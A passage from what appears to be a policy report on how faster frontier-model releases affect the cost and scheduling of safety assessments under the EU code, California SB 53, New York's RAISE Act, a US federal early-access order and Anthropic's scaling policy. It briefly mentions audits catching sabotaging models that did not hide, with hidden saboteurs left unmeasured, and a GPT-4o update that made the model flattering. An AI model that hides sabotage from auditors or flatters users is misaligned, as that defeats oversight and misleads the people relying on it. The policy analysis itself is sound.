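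In the high estimate for a model like Opus 4.6, automated tests cost $7.5 million and staff cost $24 million. Halving staff costs through automation would save $12 million, but that saving would disappear if the tests became 2.6 times as expensive. This could happen within a year, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose at least threefold a year up to late 2025.

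Newer models don't always cost more to test, though. On programming tasks, Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 at about half the cost per task, according to Anthropic. In the low estimate, where tests cost $0.15 million and staff cost $1.2 million, the same halving of staff costs would offset a fivefold increase in the price of tests. A company that can't afford the increase can still run the longest tests on fewer snapshots. A developer may also gladly pay more for computing power if it saves a week before release.

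### Whether models now get more testing

Anthropic's audits give the best evidence that automation has led to more testing, not just faster testing. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the company ran about 1,150 handwritten scenarios twice each, producing about 2,300 sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method. Two months earlier, it had run about 770 scenarios three times each for Opus 4.6, so the number of transcripts hardly changed. The later audit covered about 50% more situations but gave less information about rare behaviour in each one.

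Automation also lets Anthropic do work that would be impractical by hand. For Opus 4.6, it added about fifty rounds of open-ended audits. In each round, twenty auditors worked in parallel, and a model read their findings and proposed twenty new directions to investigate. These investigations, at least a thousand in all, clarified several narrow faults, and none contradicted the main audit. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying the model internally, which gives some protection against the harm inside a company that Hobbhahn worries about.

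No comparable public series exists for OpenAI, Google or xAI, and Anthropic's figures leave out the hours people spent reading transcripts. An audit can double in size while people still read only a few dozen conversations. Two hours were enough to catch saboteurs that didn't hide, but nobody has shown how long it would take to catch one that hid.

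## Rules that require safety work per model or on a timetable

Laws and company policies require developers to do some safety work whether or not it is profitable. A rule can require a full assessment for every new model, only after a large enough jump in capability, or on fixed dates. Which trigger the rule uses affects how much more developers must spend on safety work when they release models more often.

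Suppose a full assessment costs $10 million, the working figure used earlier for testing one model. Large jumps in capability come twice a year, and a developer can confirm for $1 million that any other release is not one of them. The yearly cost is then:

| Releases a year | Assess every new model | Assess large jumps | Assess every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
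| 4 | $40 million | $22 million | $20 million |
| 8 | $80 million | $26 million | $20 million |

Faster releases by themselves multiply the cost only under the rule that requires safety work for every new model. If they also bring faster progress, the capability rule becomes expensive too. With eight releases and four large jumps in capability a year, it would cost $44 million. Most actual rules combine two or three of these triggers.

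### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", such as by helping with weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

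The main trigger is a new model. Before putting one on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, describe the tests, and include at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Fifteen business days is three weeks, half the time Opus 4.7 spent as Anthropic's flagship.

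The code also requires that testers have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations, and it gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. The same standard applies to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally bring in. By comparison, the US government's testers had one week for each set of tests on Opus 4.6. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, or 22 percent of GPT-5's time as flagship and 67 percent of Opus 4.7's. The 20-day figure is an example, not a strict minimum. Familiar tests may need less time, and several teams can work at once.

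A signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For each type of risk, it has to show three things:

1. The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the older model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in its design, behaviour, tools or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

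The company can then skip the outside evaluators, regular updates and public summary for that model, but it still has to write a Model Report and justify the comparison. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4.8, but the code's benchmark condition is stricter than a comparison on one overall index. Opus 4.8 outscored the stronger Mythos Preview on two biology tests, so to meet that condition Anthropic would have had to show that those results did not matter.

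The allowance has a weakness when models are short-lived. If the older model turns out not to be safe enough to serve as a reference, the company has six months to find another reference or do the safety work it skipped. A model that loses half its market share in twelve weeks could earn most of its revenue before that deadline.

The code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model, its behaviour and its tools have stayed the same or a more capable model will follow within a month. Few flagship models now last six months, and developers normally freeze a model's weights before release. Most of the code's burden on a short-lived model therefore comes from the assessment before release.

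Some changes require a new assessment between those dates, such as further post-training that materially changes a model's behaviour, access to new tools, or a serious incident. These triggers cover more than changes in capability. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, changed its behaviour much more than its abilities, so a rule based only on capability would not have covered it. But a company has to notice such a change before acting on it, and OpenAI did not foresee that one.

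### California and New York

California's SB 53 also applies to each new model, but it regulates publication more than testing. According to the National Law Review, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and for each "substantially modified" version of an existing one, at or before release. Every covered developer must list basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this is enough, so a company that already publishes a full card on the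 day of release has little to add. The law would now bar xAI from publishing a card six weeks after release, as it did for Grok 4.

The section sets no minimum number of tests or testing time. A large developer must publish and follow its own safety framework, which it can change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat the same kind of update differently.

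SB 53 gives large developers two duties that recur on a timetable, so the cost of each does not rise with the number of releases. They must review their frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's and adopted that state's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.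 Developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, and large developers will have the most significant duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

One system card will probably satisfy much of both laws, so the second state's rules should not double the cost. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some of New York's provisions differ markedly from California's and that a new state office can write further rules. California may also reduce duplicate reporting by accepting compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

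### The federal order on early access

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory licence.

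The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may include operators of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but Trump withdrew it, reportedly over concern that it would hold American companies back against Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For a flagship that lasts 42 days, 14 days is a third of its lifetime and 90 days is more than twice its lifetime.

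The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count under the order based on their skill at hacking, using a classified test. Because the threshold is secret, companies can't easily game it or plan for it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether models still in development were likely to count. The order allows them to ask.

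In August, the White House presented the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which agreed to it. The White House had still not published the text by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

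The same sources said the developer's own staff would have only limited access to the model during the review. This reduces the risk from using an unreleased model inside the company, but it could also stop the developer from running its own tests during those weeks. If it did, 30 days of government review and 28 days of testing under the EU code would take 58 days in total, because they couldn't overlap. The framework is voluntary, though, and 30 days is the maximum.

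The government also has separate testing agreements. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### How Anthropic changed its own trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has used all three kinds of trigger. The company's public log of revisions, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in May, is a rare account of how a timetable worked in practice.

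The first version, from September 2023, allowed no more than three months between rounds of tests. It also called for a safety margin, so that the tests would give warning before a model scaled up sixfold became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent round three days late, and that the extra days had improved the tests. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted its methods could not predict the margin with confidence.

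Version 2, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. So a developer can run short of testing time under a calendar rule even when no release is near. Version 2 also contained the capability trigger that led to the long assessment of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) said that fixed capability thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but the company could not tell from the results whether the risk was low or high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish.

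A late result can still be useful, mainly when the trial shows that an older model gives dangerous help, because a stronger successor probably does too. If the trial finds no such help, the successor still needs its own test.

Version 3 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from all the company's deployed models, taking safeguards into account. Some reports need a review by outside experts, and an April revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, to request one. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, changed the biological and chemical weapons threshold and refined the rules for updates on individual models between reports.

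Those updates keep part of the old capability trigger, since a significantly more capable model still needs its own public analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report. For other models, Anthropic can carry over earlier conclusions, as it did for Opus 4.8. It still tests each new model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards and publishes a system card. The timetable has therefore reduced repeated writing about overall risk much more than it has reduced testing.

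### What a common floor changes

A developer that tests for four weeks while its rivals test for one loses customers to them. If a rule makes everyone test for four weeks, nobody gains a lead by stopping early. Each company still loses the extra revenue its new model would have earned in those weeks, but it would lose more if customers left for good.

Current rules provide only part of such a floor. The EU code is the most specific. It requires outside evaluators and up-to-date tests, but companies may comply with the Act in another way. Under SB 53, a developer can still save money by testing less, though a large one must publish a summary of what it did and follow its own framework. The federal review is voluntary and excludes open models, so it doesn't slow rivals that release their weights, including the leading Chinese developers.

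A floor also costs small companies a larger share of revenue. Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold, assesses each model as thoroughly as Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6. If each assessment costs $10 million, the developer would spend 2 percent of its revenue on assessments with one release a year, 8 percent with four and 16 percent with eight. Eight assessments would cost Anthropic about 0.1 percent of its annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

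Legislators have tried to limit this problem. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies above the revenue threshold, and the EU code allows small and medium-sized companies to write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) is a free template, based on the EU code, that any developer can adapt. It saves drafting, but staff probably cost far more than drafting. The exemptions also have a drawback, because a company with low revenue can still release a model as dangerous as a larger company's.

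Smaller developers worry about reputation as well as cost. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Others think the exclusion of open models will help companies that are trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Both could be right, because a bank might pay more for a model that the government has reviewed, while a start-up might take the one that comes out first.

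### What compliance costs

Neither the EU code nor the reporting section of SB 53 contains an estimate of compliance costs. The earlier estimate for a model like Opus 4.6, about $2 million to $34 million, is a rough guide to the cost of a thorough assessment. Its low case assumed one month of staff time, about the same as the EU code's 20 business days.

A rule costs a developer only what it would not have spent anyway, so the rule costs less than the work it requires. Suppose one company already spends $9 million on assessing each model and another spends $2 million, and a new rule requires work worth $10 million. The rule costs the first company $1 million per model and the second $8 million. Attributing the full $10 million to the rule would greatly exaggerate its effect on careful developers.

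If shorter lifetimes lead to eight releases a year, the rule costs the careful company an extra $8 million a year and the other company an extra $64 million. The companies that were doing the least safety work therefore have the most to gain from releasing fewer models or from a loose definition of a new model. These figures exclude the cost of delay, which could exceed the cost of the assessment for either company.

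### Disputes over what counts as a new model

Under a capability trigger, a developer saves money if it can describe a release as a minor update. It may do so in good faith. But when OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and needed no system card, outsiders had no agreed measure for checking that decision.

A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor can also miss a series of small gains. Suppose it requires a full assessment when a model scores at least five points higher than its predecessor on some index, and every release gains three points. Ten releases would then add 30 points without a full assessment. If the rule instead compares each model with the last one that received a full assessment, every second release needs one. Anthropic's version 2 made the comparison this way. The EU code requires the reference model to have completed the full process itself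 or to have been on the market before the code came out, which should also make it harder for a long series of small gains to avoid a full assessment.

A single index may be a poor measure because it can hide progress at one dangerous task. A developer could set a low threshold so that doubtful cases get a full assessment. This is safer, but the cost approaches that of assessing every model.

SB 53 lets the developer set the criteria for a substantial modification, whereas the federal order leaves the decision to the government. The developer knows more about its model but has a reason to classify it as a minor update. Officials don't have that motive, but when they decide in secret, outsiders can't challenge the decision. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the federal approach amounted to an arbitrary "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible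 Innovation, which wants stricter rules, also objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work.

### Models that fall between two dates

A calendar rule avoids these disputes, since nobody can argue about whether six months have passed. Its weakness is that a model may come and go between two reports. If reports appear every C days and a model is the flagship for L days, with L shorter than C, the chance that a report appears during that time is

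L / C

If release dates are unrelated to report dates, a flagship that lasts 42 days has a 46 percent chance of still being the flagship when a report falls due every three months, and a 23 percent chance when reports are due every six months. The average wait for the next report is half the interval, or about 91 days with reports every six months. By then, the developer would have replaced both the flagship and its successor, if the successor also lasted 42 days.

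| Time as flagship | Reports every three months | Reports every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 46 percent | 23 percent |
| 70 days | 77 percent | 38 percent |
| 127 days | 100 percent | 70 percent |

A developer could also release models just after a report, either to avoid scrutiny or because staff who have finished the report are then free to work on a launch.

These gaps would be dangerous if the reports were the only safety work. A timetable is much better suited to questions about the whole company, such as how well it protects its models from theft or how it uses unreleased models. The answers change more slowly than the product line, and one report can cover them all. Anthropic follows this division fairly closely by combining regular reports with extra analyses for large jumps and tests at each release. The cost of this approach still rises with the number of releases, but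 by less than if the company wrote a complete case for each one.

### Testing during training

Developers can also begin the required work earlier. The EU code already asks for lighter evaluations throughout a model's development. Each company chooses when to run them, such as after using a certain amount of computing power, at a certain stage of training or when more staff gain access. Automated tests are enough for these evaluations, and a worrying result should lead to a fuller assessment.

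One reason for this is Hobbhahn's point that a model can cause harm before its release, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's new review before internal use and SB 53's three-monthly summaries both address this danger, but the summaries can easily miss a model that staff began using last week.

Early testing can also shorten the delay before release. Suppose an assessment needs 20 business days, and testers can do 12 days of the work on snapshots while training continues. That leaves eight business days, or about 11 calendar days, after the developer freezes the model. For a flagship that lasts 42 days, the delay falls from 67 percent of its lifetime to 27 percent. Early testing also gives the developer time to fix faults before training ends.

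The saving depends on how closely the snapshot resembles the finished model. If later training changes the model enough that testers must repeat half of the early work, they need 14 business days at the end, and the delay rises to 47 percent of the lifetime. The developer also pays for more test runs, which is often worthwhile when a day of delay costs more than a day of testing.

Under the federal framework, by contrast, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' sources. The advantage is that reviewers see nearly the same model that customers will use. But the review then falls in the weeks when delay is most expensive, and the developer has little time to act on the findings. Giving outsiders early access, followed by a short check of the finished model, would keep most of the advantage with less delay. Developers would have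 to trust outsiders with unfinished models for months, and the outsiders would need enough staff to follow several training runs at once.
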